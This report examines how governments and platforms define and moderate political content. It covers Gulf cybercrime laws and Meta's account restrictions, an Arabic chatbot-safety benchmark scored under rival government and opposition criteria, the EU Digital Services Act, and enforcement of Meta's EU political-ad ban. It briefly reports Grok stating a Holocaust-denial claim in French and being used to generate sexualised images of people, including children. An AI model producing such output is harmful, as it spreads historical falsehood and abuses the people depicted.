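Meta's *How we assess reports of content violating local law* describes a five-part test of legality, legitimacy, necessity, proportionality and external risks. In March 2026 the UAE asked Meta to restrict 18 Facebook and Instagram accounts for reporting on regional conflicts and security. Meta found that the content did not break its own rules but restricted the accounts anyway, according to Amnesty International's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts*. In April Meta disclosed that it had removed or restricted content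 after a Saudi request covering 144 accounts and pages.

In August, Saudi Arabia made a further request covering 183 accounts and pages. Meta's *Case studies* gives Article 6 as the legal basis and describes the material as reporting on conflicts and security, political satire, political speech and content "deemed to contravene religious sensitivities". Meta calls some of the material political, but the Saudi clause on public order and religious values does not use that word.

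Meta sometimes refuses part of a request. In a case from Vietnam on the same page, it restricted 23 pages and profiles and left 77 alone. But in the Gulf it has withheld whole accounts. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms, reports that since 30 April 2026 Facebook users in Saudi Arabia have been unable to see the accounts of two rights groups, a Saudi researcher and a human rights defender. Article 6 is about material, but blocking an account applies it to the speaker and hides any harmless posts on the account.

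### The case for the rules and the case against

Saudi officials present the cybercrime law as protection for society. Its aims include protecting "public Interest, morals, and common values", according to the text published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Prosecutors say it also protects the economy, according to Saudi Gazette's *Anti-Cyber Crime Law aims to protect the national economy* (2022). In the UAE, the head of the National Media Authority blames platforms for rewarding misleading content and wants them to stop and take responsibility for the harm it does, according to Abigael's *Making fear and anger profitable fuels fake news* (2026).

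After American and Israeli strikes on Iran started a war on 28 February 2026, Iran attacked targets in the Gulf, and governments there warned residents against sharing footage or unofficial news. Amnesty International counts more than 1,000 arrests across the region, including at least 375 in the UAE between 3 March and 8 April.

One UAE prosecution combined three different kinds of content. Gulf News' *UAE refers 25 to fast-track trial over AI videos and security-related misinformation* describes one group accused of posting real videos of missiles and interceptions, another accused of posting AI-made or mislabelled videos, and a third accused of praising a hostile state and its leaders. The Attorney General argued that real footage could expose the country's defences and cause panic, and that fabricated footage misled the public.

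The argument is strongest for fabricated clips. For real clips, its strength depends on what they reveal, and a video of smoke over a hotel reveals less than one of an air-defence battery. A detector for AI-generated video would help with only part of the second group's posts. To moderate the rest, a model would have to estimate military value or recognise admiration for an enemy.

Amnesty accepts that states may act against misinformation and protect national security in wartime, but objects that the laws are vague and the bans sweeping. It says restrictions on speech should be precise, necessary and proportionate. In *Criminalizing Truth* (2026), the Committee to Protect Journalists objects to bans in all six Gulf monarchies on filming the attacks and on sharing or even commenting on footage of them. In ALQST's *Meta blocks human rights accounts from reaching audiences*, rights groups complain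 that the Saudi and Emirati governments have long used cybercrime laws against peaceful critics, and that Meta now cites the same laws when it blocks accounts.

Amnesty reports that since April 2026 Kuwait can revoke the nationality of anyone who has "promoted principles liable to undermine the country's economic, social, or political system". Neither the UAE's media law nor Saudi Arabia's Article 6 includes this penalty. On 26 April Kuwait stripped more than 1,200 people of their nationality in a decree that gave no reasons, so the decree does not show how many of them lost it over something they had posted.

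### One answer judged from two sides

Governments and their critics can disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful, as well as about what people may say. Ashraf, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the disagreement over chatbot answers in *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation*. They put 5,799 Arabic questions to five language models. They adapted 2,726 of these questions from a Chinese safety test by replacing Chinese references with Arab ones. For example, a question about the Nanjing Massacre became one about the Port Said Stadium massacre in Egypt.

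The other 3,073 questions covered sensitive subjects in the 22 Arabic-speaking countries, such as repression, elections, history and social customs. The researchers wrote them in three versions: a direct question, a disguised one, and a harmless one that contained sensitive words. GPT-4o, one of the five models tested, also judged the answers.

The researchers used one set of criteria for culture and regional disputes, favouring respect for Arab customs and support for Arab countries' claims. They wrote two sets for contested subjects. On political repression, a safe answer should "refute the claims against the government" from the government's viewpoint, and confirm the opposition's account from the opposition's viewpoint. The table gives the share of answers that GPT-4o judged harmful.

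| Model | General risks | Regional subjects, government view | Regional subjects, opposition view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 54.9% | 33.5% |
| Jais | 17.7% | 58.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2 | 23.1% | 56.0% | 36.7% |
| AceGPT | 35.3% | 62.7% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3 | 32.5% | 77.5% | 53.1% |

Every model did worse under the government's criteria than under the opposition's. Ashraf and colleagues take this as a sign that governments may be stricter about controversial subjects, but they wrote both sets of criteria themselves, so the gap partly reflects the wording they chose. The government's criteria produced more verdicts of "harmful" on repression, human rights and history, while the opposition's produced more on governance and party politics.

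Some answers must have failed both ways. Llama 3 gave 2,382 harmful answers on regional subjects by the government's criteria and 1,633 by the opposition's. Up to 662 of these were on culture and regional disputes, where both columns use the same criteria. That leaves 2,239 contested questions, and the number of answers to them that failed both tests is at least

$$(2{,}382 - 662) + (1{,}633 - 662) - 2{,}239 = 452$$

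or about a fifth. This isn't surprising, because an answer that sets out both sides without endorsing either would fail a strict reading of both sets. So might a refusal. "Harmful" in this study often means only that an answer didn't take the required side. One harmless question asked how Lebanon's government could fight corruption, and the judge marked a helpful answer as unsafe for the opposition because it did not confirm that the government was corrupt.

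The exact percentages warrant caution. Human labelers agreed with only 54.8 percent of GPT-4o's "unsafe" flags on Arabic answers, and that check covered the general risks, not the regional subjects. The scoring was also not entirely consistent. One printed example passes the government's test despite a "no" on a question where the criteria call for "yes".

A single "government view" is also unlikely to fit all 22 countries. One of the questions is whether Hezbollah is a terrorist organisation. Gulf governments say it is, while in Lebanon the group has long held seats in parliament. A developer using this method for one country would need that country's official positions and would have to update them whenever they changed.

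### Jais and other Gulf-built models

Jais, built in Abu Dhabi, is the best-documented Gulf model in the study. Ashraf and colleagues mostly work at the Abu Dhabi university that helped develop it. They used the public web version, which combines safety training with a hate-speech detector and a keyword filter. It gave the shortest answers of the five models, averaging 71 words against 248 for Llama 3, and tended to refuse direct questions on risky subjects.

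Jais did not consistently follow a government line. Asked whether Lebanon's government tolerated corruption for personal gain, it denied this and praised official efforts at transparency. When told that many people believed the government did so and asked for examples, it gave some, including officials pocketing money meant for waste disposal. The first answer met the government's criteria but not the opposition's, while the second met only the opposition's.

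Being built in the Gulf also did not bring Jais closer to official positions overall. By the government's criteria, it gave slightly more harmful answers than GPT-4o, an American model, and Qwen2, a Chinese one. Some of those answers may have been refusals, which do not defend a government. AceGPT, which a Saudi university developed with partners in Shenzhen, did worse than Jais by the same criteria.

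All five models are now well out of date. The study did not test Abu Dhabi's Falcon or Qatar's Fanar, and it predates Saudi Arabia's Humain Chat, so its results for Jais do not show how those systems answer. A simple first test would be to ask them the same pair of Lebanon questions, preferably replacing Lebanon with the model's home country.

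## The EU Digital Services Act: national definitions under one law

The European Union (EU) has neither China's question banks nor the Gulf states' lists of protected subjects. The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, tells social networks, search engines and other online intermediaries how to handle illegal content, but leaves it to other laws to decide which content is illegal. Article 3 defines 24 terms, including "advertisement" and "content moderation", and political content is not one of them. (The TTPA, a separate regulation, defines political advertising.)

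### Definitions borrowed from 27 countries

Under Article 3(h), content is illegal if it breaks EU law or the law of "any Member State", whatever that law is about, as long as the national law complies with EU law. A national parliament can therefore make new kinds of content illegal without any change to the DSA. Criticism of a religion's founder, or a call for schools to teach in a minority language, is legal unless a valid law prohibits it. *Illegal content*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, describes the definition as left to individual national laws.

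The condition about EU law is easy to overlook, and a classifier can't check it. A classifier can learn what a statute prohibits from a few thousand labelled examples, but it can't learn from them whether a court would uphold the statute.

The definition also leaves open which country's law a company should apply, as Verfassungsblog (2024) argued. If someone in Vienna posts a joke that is legal in Austria but a crime in another member state, a literal reading of "any Member State" could make the joke illegal across the EU.

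The DSA's rules on removal orders suggest a narrower reading. Under Article 9, an order from a court or authority must cite the law, explain why the content breaks it, and identify the content, for example by its web address. The order must not cover more territory than is "strictly necessary". The preamble adds that an order should normally apply only in the country that issued it, unless the content breaks EU law directly or the authority thinks the rights at stake need wider protection. As a result, platforms usually withhold the content only in that country.

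Companies decide most cases without an order. Anyone can report a post, but the report makes the company legally aware of illegal content only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Many disputed political posts would not meet that test, so a company can often leave them up without losing its protection from liability. Article 8 bars any general obligation to monitor what users post, but large companies run classifiers anyway, mostly to enforce their own rules.

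A company that hides a post must give its author reasons, including the law or company rule it relied on, whether software made the decision, and where the restriction applies. So if Bluesky's German labelling service hides a post, its author should learn which law the post broke, even though Bluesky publishes no definition of the label.

### Holocaust denial and Grok's posts

European countries differ on when denying the Holocaust is a crime. France has punished denial since 1990, with up to a year in prison. Germany allows up to five years if the denial is public and liable to disturb the peace. A 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish denial that is likely to incite violence or hatred, but they may leave other denial legal. A denial in calm, pseudo-academic prose could therefore be a crime in France and legal in a country that applies only the minimum.

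A classifier has to recognise a claim to apply the French rule, and also has to estimate the claim's effect on readers to apply the EU minimum. Under either rule, it may wrongly flag a museum for quoting a denier to refute him.

In November 2025 Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection against typhus, a common claim among Holocaust deniers. It later posted a correction. Paris prosecutors added the episode to an existing investigation of X. By the time police searched the company's Paris office on 3 February 2026, the investigation covered both Holocaust denial and sexualised images of women and children, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026).

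Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May prosecutors announced that investigating judges were taking over the case, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). The prosecutors asked the judges to place Musk, former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, which can lead to a trial. Musk had earlier called the investigation "politically motivated". In late August Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was still calling for formal proceedings against him, in a forthcoming book described in Noude's *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse* (2026). The case was still under investigation then and had not settled who is responsible under French law when a chatbot denies the Holocaust.

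The DSA may not help X much here, because its protection from liability covers information "provided by a recipient of the service", meaning a user, and Grok's posts came from the company's own model. Prosecutors in the EU have to establish responsibility under national law, whereas China's rules treat the provider as the producer of a chatbot's answers and make it responsible for them.

This is one of the easier conflicts between national rules for a chatbot's developer to handle. An accurate answer about Auschwitz is legal in every member state, so the developer can follow the French rule everywhere without making the chatbot's answers less accurate. A social network that applied the French rule everywhere would remove some posts that are legal where their authors live.

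### Hungary's 2021 law

The EU's highest court had to decide in *Commission v Hungary* whether a national definition of harmful content complied with EU law. In June 2021, the Hungarian parliament was considering tougher penalties for child sexual abuse when last-minute amendments added limits on what minors could see (Sorbán, 2026, *CJEU*). The limits applied to content that promotes or portrays homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity that differs from the sex assigned at birth.

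Broadcasters could show programmes with such a theme as a "defining element" only at certain hours. Advertisers could not show the theme to anyone under 18, and another provision kept such content from minors more generally, including online. The law also restricted the subject in schools. Because the rule covered content that "portrays" the theme, a programme could fall under it without taking a position. A chatbot's neutral answer to a teenager's question about same-sex marriage might also have fallen under it.

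The European Commission, which enforces EU law, took Hungary to court in late 2022. Fifteen member states and the European Parliament intervened on the Commission's side. On 21 April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against Hungary on every ground.

Hungary's main defence was child protection. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Values of the European Union* (2026) says member states have some freedom to decide which content harms minors where the EU has no common rule. But they can't use that freedom to discriminate, and the Hungarian law presumed that any portrayal of homosexuality was harmful "whatever its specific content". The court's *Monthly Case Law Digest April 2026* (2026) reports that the limits on broadcasting hours did not apply to programmes whose defining element was a heterosexual character's orientation. In the court's view, this undermined the essence of the ban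 on discrimination, so no aim could justify it.

Hungary also relied on parents' right to have their children taught according to their convictions. The court found that restricting such content in public deprived parents of a choice. Those affected included parents whose convictions led them to want their child to see a programme about a gay couple.

The court also rejected the national-identity argument, holding that a country can't invoke its identity to justify a law that breaches the values in Article 2 of the EU's founding treaty, such as dignity, equality and minority rights. This was the first time it had found a separate breach of Article 2 in a case against a member state. De Groot (2026), in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*, notes that it was also the court's first finding of a violation of human dignity.

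Sorbán reads the judgment as binding member states to EU values even in purely domestic legislation. That would narrow the range of national definitions a company has to follow, though the court still let countries differ somewhat on what is suitable for children.

### A filter built on the Hungarian rule

A video service might have trained a classifier to detect portrayals of homosexuality and hidden the matches from under-18s in Hungary. Before the judgment, the company could have cited a national statute. Now the filter has no basis in Article 3(h), and arguably never had one, because the court was interpreting existing EU law. If the company told an author that a video broke the Hungarian law, that reason would be invalid.

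The company might try to keep the filter under its own terms. Article 14 lets companies set their own terms, but they must enforce them with "due regard" to fundamental rights. A term that repeats a rule the court found discriminatory would be hard to defend.

An age filter is still possible. The court said that services can protect minors from unsuitable programmes without singling out a sexual orientation, so a classifier could look for explicit sex or violence regardless of who is involved. Its developers could test it on pairs of scenes that differ only in whether the couple is a man and a woman or two women. If the labels differ, the classifier is probably still applying the Hungarian rule.

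If the company put the rule in a written policy that the model reads at run time, someone can remove it by deleting a paragraph. If the company trained a classifier on labels that followed the Hungarian law, it has to relabel the data and retrain the classifier, and do the same for any other model that learned from the classifier's output.

The company's location would also have mattered during the almost five years between the law and the judgment. Under EU e-commerce rules, an online service generally answers to the country where it is established. The court found that Hungary's ban unlawfully restricted services from other member states. A company based in Ireland therefore had one more argument for ignoring the ban than a company in Budapest did.

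A member state can more easily order a foreign company to act on one illegal post than impose a whole category of banned content on it. According to the DSA's preamble, orders to remove specific posts do not in principle restrict the company's freedom to provide services, so they don't need the special justification required by the electronic commerce rules.

### Risks to "civic discourse"

The DSA comes closest to regulating political content as such in Article 34. This article covers services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated as very large. At least once a year, their providers must assess the risks these services create, including the spread of illegal content and "negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes, and public security".

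The DSA does not define "civic discourse", so a company has to decide what the phrase covers, subject to an outside audit and the Commission's supervision. It must take account of regional and linguistic differences, including those specific to one member state. It could reasonably treat an argument about minority-language schools as civic discourse in one country and ignore it in another.

Article 34 doesn't make any post illegal. Companies must respond to the risks with "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures, which might mean changing a recommendation algorithm, adding information or adjusting moderation. The assessment must also cover harm to freedom of expression, so a classifier that removes too many legal posts about an election is also a risk. Unlike China's standard, the DSA sets no numerical threshold, so each company must decide how to weigh this risk against the others.

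### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that until then contained only Google Search and Bing. According to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026), OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold.

The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that answers users' prompts, including by searching the web. A Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot integrated into a social network, such as Grok. Two chatbots can therefore come under different parts of the DSA even if they give the same answer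 about a massacre.

OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks listed in Article 34, undergo independent audits, publish an archive of its advertisements and give researchers access to data. Reports disagree about when these duties begin. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November, and PPC Land gives the end of December. The Commission's announcement gives the company four months, "i.e. by January 2027", which fits the DSA's deadline of four months after notification. As of early December 2026, the extra duties don't apply yet, but ChatGPT already has to follow the DSA's general rules for search engines.

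It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The declared figure counts users of its search function, and many conversations don't involve a web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If the Commission disagrees, the risk assessment might cover a question about a disputed massacre when ChatGPT looks up sources but not when the model answers from its training.

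Another gap is that a user whose question ChatGPT declines to answer probably has no right to an explanation under Article 17. The article requires hosting services to give reasons when they restrict content that users provide, but a refusal restricts an answer that the model would have written. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) also points out that the DSA does not assign search engines to any of its three classes of intermediary, one of which is hosting. The risk assessment could still cover patterns of refusal, such as a model answering questions about an election in German but declining them in Hungarian.

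### The American objection

The Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee argues that the DSA pushes companies to treat political opinions as hate speech. Its staff report *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (July 2025) relies partly on material from a closed workshop that the Commission held for platforms two months earlier. An exercise on illegal hate speech at the workshop included a user's comment "we need to take back our country", which the committee considers an ordinary political phrase.

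The context weakens the committee's example, because the exercise paired the comment with a picture of a woman in a hijab and a caption calling her a terrorist in disguise. Many lawyers would see the picture and caption as possible hate speech. But the committee has a point about the comment, because a moderator who learned from this exercise might treat the phrase itself as a warning sign, and a classifier trained on such examples almost certainly would.

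The committee also cites requests from national authorities. A Polish body flagged a TikTok post that said electric cars were neither ecological nor economical, and French police asked X to remove a satirical post about immigration policy. These are better examples of officials objecting to opinions, but they are weaker evidence about the DSA itself, because national bodies made the requests and flagging a legal post does not make it illegal.

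A second report, in February 2026, developed the committee's argument about the law's reach outside the EU. Large companies tend to write one set of rules for the world, so a rule they adopt to satisfy the Commission can also lead them to remove an American's post in Ohio. Article 9 limits where an order applies, but it does not stop a company from changing its own terms everywhere.

The Commission rejects the censorship charge as unfounded. It says the DSA does not require companies to remove legal content, and that companies make more than 99 percent of their moderation decisions under their own terms. The first claim matches the text of the law. The second responds to a complaint about government orders, but the committee objects largely that companies write those terms with the regulator in mind.

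The fines so far don't support the committee's claim. PPC Land lists a €120 million fine against X in December 2025, for failures in its advertising archive and other breaches, and larger fines against the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress. But fines can't show what companies removed to avoid them. To find that out, researchers would need to compare a company's rules and its errors on legal political posts before and after the DSA took effect. Article 15 requires companies to publish accuracy indicators for their automated moderation, but not separate figures for political posts.

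Other critics worry that the Commission enforces the law too little. It opened an investigation into Grok in January 2026, after users had the chatbot undress people in photographs. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites at least 23,000 resulting images of child sexual abuse. She doubts that regulators who can't enforce the law in a case like that will be able to enforce it when people disagree about whether content is harmful.

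## Political advertising in the EU: Meta's classifier and the legal definition

The EU's Regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising (TTPA) legally defines political advertising and requires publishers to label political ads and disclose who paid for them. It has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Meta has its own, wider definition. Meta and Google had both stopped accepting political ads in the EU by the time the regulation applied, so Meta now uses its definition to decide which ads to block.

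### Two tests for the same ad

The TTPA applies to messages that someone normally pays for, that an organisation such as a party produces in-house, or that belong to a political advertising campaign. Article 3(2), which Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *The Houdini Ads*, treats such a message as political in either of two cases:

- it is by, for or on behalf of a political actor, unless it is purely private or purely commercial
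- it is "liable and designed" to influence an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or a legislative or regulatory process, at any level from the EU down to a town

Political actors include parties, candidates, members of governments and campaign organisations, and their ads usually count as political because of who sponsors them. Anyone else's ad counts only if it is both liable and designed to have an influence. Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026), in *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a study for the European Parliament, explain that an ad that sways an election doesn't count if nobody designed it to. The publisher has to judge this before the ad runs. The regulation doesn't cover official information about how to vote, opinions that people express in a personal capacity, or content under the editorial responsibility of the media.

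Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* covers four kinds of ad: those by, on behalf of or about a candidate, party or political figure; those about an election or referendum; those about a social issue "in any place where the ad is being run"; and those that the law regulates as political advertising. The fourth kind includes ads that meet the TTPA's definition, so on paper anything political under the regulation is also political for Meta. Some ads are political for Meta but not under the regulation, because Meta counts an ad about a politician no matter who pays for it, and counts an ad on a social issue if it seeks to influence public opinion, even if it doesn't seek to influence a vote or a law.

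The list of social issues varies by country. For the EU, Meta's *Prohibiting social issue, electoral and political ads in the EU*, a guide for advertisers, gives eight topics:

- civil and social rights, such as religious freedom and LGBTQ+ rights
- crime, including hate crime
- the economy, for example tax reform
- the environment, for example climate change and fossil fuels
- health, including access to care
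- immigration and refugees
- political values and the way institutions govern
- security, defence and foreign policy

Meta's list for the United States has traditionally had the same eight topics, plus education and guns. An ad calling for schools to teach in a minority language would match a listed topic in Texas, but in Slovakia a reviewer would have to fit it under civil and social rights. Meta also uses one list for all 27 member states, even though a language dispute that dominates politics in one may be unknown in another.

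An ad on a listed topic counts as political if it contains "discussion, debate or advocacy", so a question is enough. Meta's examples of ads it blocks include "How can we better tackle climate change?" and "Is socialism on the rise?" An immigration lawyer can still advertise consultations, and a carmaker a new electric model.

The two definitions give different answers for several kinds of ad. The answers for the TTPA are readings of its wording, not rulings.

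| Advertisement | Political under the TTPA? | Political for Meta in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate's video about a local salt cave | Yes, because of the sponsor, unless it is purely private or commercial | Yes, because a candidate made it |
| "We must stand up against hate crimes!" | Only if its design is to influence a vote or a law | Yes, under crime |
| "We need immigration reform now!" | Probably, since reform usually means legislation | Yes, under immigration |
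| A fact-checker's article about Donald Trump and Greenland | Probably not | Yes, because it is about a political figure |
| A call for minority-language schools | Yes, if it seeks a change in the law | Probably, under civil and social rights |
| An immigration lawyer's offer of a consultation | No | No |

### Why Meta and Google left

Google announced its withdrawal in November 2024 and completed it on 22 September 2025. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would withdraw too, and did so on 6 October. Google objected mainly to the definition, which it thought could cover "an extremely wide range of issues" that would be hard to identify reliably at scale. According to Pulse-Z, it also complained that there was no reliable central database of votes in the 27 member states. Publishers need that information because the label on a political ad must identify the election or regulatory process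 it relates to.

Meta's *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* complains more about the TTPA's targeting rules. Advertisers can use personal data to choose who sees a political ad only if the data come directly from the people concerned and those people have separately consented to this use. The TTPA also bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions. Meta wrote that the rules created "an untenable level of complexity and legal uncertainty" and that they threatened personalised advertising in general.

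The companies had reason to complain about uncertainty. The European Commission published its guidelines on the definition on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules took effect and two days after Meta had stopped running political ads in the EU. Even with the guidelines, Bressanelli and Bernardi find the criteria for issue ads "quite ad hoc". A charity's advocacy campaign or a company's ad supporting a social cause might count as political. One proposal is for each country to publish a list of political topics before every vote, much like the lists Meta writes, but Bressanelli and Bernardi warn that a government could use such a list for its own ends.

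The breadth of the legal definition is a better excuse for Google than for Meta, though. Google's earlier restrictions in the EU applied only to narrowly defined election ads. Meta had been labelling ads on social issues since 2018, under a definition broader than the law's.

Critics disagree about who is to blame for the platforms' withdrawal. Who Targets Me's *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU's political ad regulation* (2026) argues that the TTPA overreached by limiting targeting, and that the platforms would probably have stayed if it had only required transparency and checks on advertisers. *Open Letter Meta*, from civil society groups, objects that the ban frees the platforms from their duties under the TTPA while many of the ads keep running. Bressanelli and Bernardi describe the withdrawal as risk avoidance, and mention doubts that a company of Google's size lacked the resources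 to identify issue ads.

### A ban still needs a classifier

Both companies still have to decide which ads are political, even after leaving the market. Hunyadi and colleagues point out that the companies have to identify political ads and block them to stay outside the TTPA. The Commission's election guidelines under the DSA also ask platforms that ban political ads to enforce the ban properly.

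The ban may have made political ads harder to identify. Before October 2025, honest advertisers declared their political ads and added a "Paid for by" notice, so the classifier only had to catch the others. Now Meta blocks any ad that carries the notice, so anyone who still wants to run a political ad has to leave it undeclared. Meta's system then has to identify the ad from its text, images, video, targeting and linked page. The system can also review an ad again after it starts running.

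Meta already had a poor record of detecting undeclared political ads. The 2022 audit by Le Pochat and colleagues, which found the 53-fold gap between countries in missed ads, also found that Facebook missed 61 percent more undeclared political ads worldwide than it flagged. In the United States, 55 percent of the ads it flagged were not political, while elsewhere the main problem was missed ads. The audit also found that advertisers kept running undeclared political ads during a temporary ban on them in the United States.

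### Ads that got through

The best evidence on Meta's ban on political ads in the EU comes from Hungary, which voted on 12 April 2026. Fidesz, then the ruling party, had spent more on Google and Meta ads in the 2024 European election than any other party in the EU. Lakmusz's *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026) describes a count by Political Capital, a Hungarian think tank that searched Meta's public ad library for ads by Fidesz's 106 constituency candidates. Between 1 and 25 January, 14 of them placed 181 ads. Meta classified 19 of these ads (about 10 percent) as political and took them down, while the other 162 ran.

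Lakmusz, a fact-checking site, saw no clear difference between the ads that Meta removed and the ones it left up. Zita Kelei, the most active of the 14, advertised two similar posts about opinion polls within a week, and Meta removed only one of them. Meta also removed a video by another candidate, Zsolt Papp, about cooperation between the chamber of agriculture and an animal protection foundation, but not his video about a salt cave.

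Political Capital's other counts gave very different results. They appear in *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring brief from the Berlin civil liberties group Liberties; in Krekó and Molnár's later article, also called *The Houdini Ads*; and in Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026).

| Advertiser | Ads | Share Meta classed as political | Date of check |
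|---|---|---|---|
| Three pages promoting the justice minister, who was a candidate | 1,257 | 4% | 26 January |
| 14 Fidesz candidates | 181 | 10% | 25 January |
| 20 pages affiliated with Fidesz | 456 | 31% | 13 February |
| The same 20 pages | 456 | 71% | 16 February |
| National Resistance Movement, AI-generated videos | 76 | 62% | 4 December |
| The same campaign, later | 94 | 95% | mid-February |
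| Kutyakalandok ("Dog Adventures"), AI-generated videos | 121 | 100% | after the campaign |

Part of the variation comes from timing. Over three days in February, Meta more than doubled the number of ads from Fidesz pages that it classed as political, so it may also have labelled some of the 162 candidate ads later. A late label helps researchers, because Meta publishes spending figures only for ads it classes as political, but by then the audience has seen the ad. The National Resistance Movement, a pro-government group, had spent at least 56 million forints (about €148,000) on its videos by mid-February. The most popular video had 28 million views, and Hungary has fewer than 10 million people.

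The type of ad probably matters too. The National Resistance Movement's videos were mostly attacks on the opposition leader, Péter Magyar, while the pages promoting the justice minister looked like lifestyle magazines or regional news sites. The 4 percent figure is also accurate only if all 1,257 of those ads were political, and some may have been nonpolitical filler.

Google did worse than Meta in the cases that could be checked. Hunyadi and colleagues found that it had classified two essentially identical government ads about "the West's puppets" and taxes under "Beauty and Personal Care" and "Arts and Entertainment". During the campaign, Political Capital reported 15 ads to Google that were substantially the same as material Meta had already removed. According to Alliance4Europe, Google removed none of them and sent no written reply.

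Political ads also ran on Meta outside Hungary despite the company's ban. Cyprus elected its parliament on 24 May 2026, and the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory (MedDMO) monitored thousands of ads during the campaign. It found that Meta and TikTok, which also bans political ads, repeatedly sold them to candidates and anonymous buyers, as Carolan (2026) reports in *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation*. Many candidates bought the ads through their official accounts. MedDMO's *Anonymous third-party paid political advertising in the Cyprus 2026 parliamentary elections* traces more than 450 ads to five anonymous operations. These are counts of ads that ran, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reports that politicians in Ireland were still advertising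 on Meta in September 2026, and that the company rejected the ads when someone pointed them out.

Still, the ban removed a lot of advertising. In the first nine months of 2025, advertisers in Hungary spent about €10.6 million on political ads on Google and Meta, and government-affiliated ones paid 87 percent of it. After the ban, most of the big spenders stopped advertising there or switched to ads that were much less political. Journalists at Lakmusz consider the net effect positive because the ban disrupted Fidesz's propaganda, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026). In Germany, Who Targets Me found that only a few hundred ads mentioning the main parties got through over several months, and that they reached few people. It thinks the centrist parties lost the most from the ban, because the far-right AfD had accounted for less than 3 percent of political ad spending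 before the 2025 federal election.

### Ads that Meta blocked

There are no comparable figures for ads that Meta blocked by mistake. Researchers can find missed ads in the public library, but ads that Meta rejects before launch generally never appear there, so the only evidence is testimony from the advertisers.

Faktograf, a Croatian fact-checking site, told SEE Check for *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban* that Meta approved none of its ads immediately after the ban. Faktograf then changed its approach, and most of its ads about Croatian and European politics now pass. Its ads about American politics do not, and Meta rejected every ad for its articles on Trump's threats toward Greenland. Although Meta adopted the ban in response to a European law about European votes, its policy covers any ad "about" a political figure. Meta therefore applied its rule correctly when it rejected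 the ads about Trump, and erred when it approved the ads about Croatian politicians.

Charities have the same problem on a larger scale. The ban applies only to paid ads, so charities can still post. The European Fundraising Association (2025) exaggerated when it predicted that the ban would remove almost all civil society publications from Meta's platforms. According to Adnuntius, an advertising technology company, the association later surveyed 170 organisations in 12 EU countries, and most respondents said the TTPA was harming their freedom of expression and ability to operate.

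The survey is evidence of how charities experience the ban, but it can't be used to estimate the classifier's false positives. Meta lists "We must stand together and support refugees" as an example of an ad it does not allow, so rejecting such an ad from a refugee charity is a correct application of its policy. Respondents also blamed the TTPA for a ban that is partly Meta's choice. The regulation would let the same charity run the ad, with a label if it counted as political.

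### Definition, classifier or evasion

Meta's definition explains much of the harm to charities and fact-checkers, but it doesn't explain the missed ads in Hungary well. A registered candidate's ad is political under both definitions unless it is purely private or commercial, and Meta's English wording doesn't include that exception. Political Capital considered the classification of these pages beyond question.

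Liberties noticed that the Hungarian version of Meta's policy can be read more narrowly than the English one, so that a candidate's ad counts as political only if it tries to influence the election. Meta's decisions in Hungary fit this narrower reading better, because many of the ads it allowed promoted local events or government services without asking for a vote. Liberties accepts that the difference may be a translation error, but also suspects that the narrower wording suits Meta, which can avoid blocking politicians outright while maintaining that it enforces its ban in good faith.

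The National Resistance Movement advertised one of its videos in 30 versions that differed only in their target audience, and Meta classed 21 as political and 9 as not. No reading of the policy explains this difference, because the sponsor, content and rule were the same each time. Meta's review can take targeting into account, but neither definition makes an ad less political because of who sees it. The fault therefore has to be in the classifier or in the way Meta selects ads for review.

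Hunyadi and colleagues suggest several causes, including weak algorithms, too little human oversight in a small market with its own language, and a lack of will. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these were responsible. Political Capital's *Political campaigning on social media in the "post-reality" and post-advertisement era* (2026) found that the filters had improved by April, which suggests some of the earlier failures were avoidable.

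Other ads were designed to get past the filter. A government campaign showed Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's face on street billboards but left it out of the version for Meta, which approved the ad as non-political. The National Resistance Movement advertised a cartoon in which a fox warns animals on the banks of the Tisza about a costly property tax. The Tisza is a river, but Tisza is also the opposition party that the government accused of planning new taxes. Hungarian viewers would have understood the reference immediately. A classifier would need information about the party, the river and the tax dispute, which a general description of "political" in its instructions wouldn't supply.

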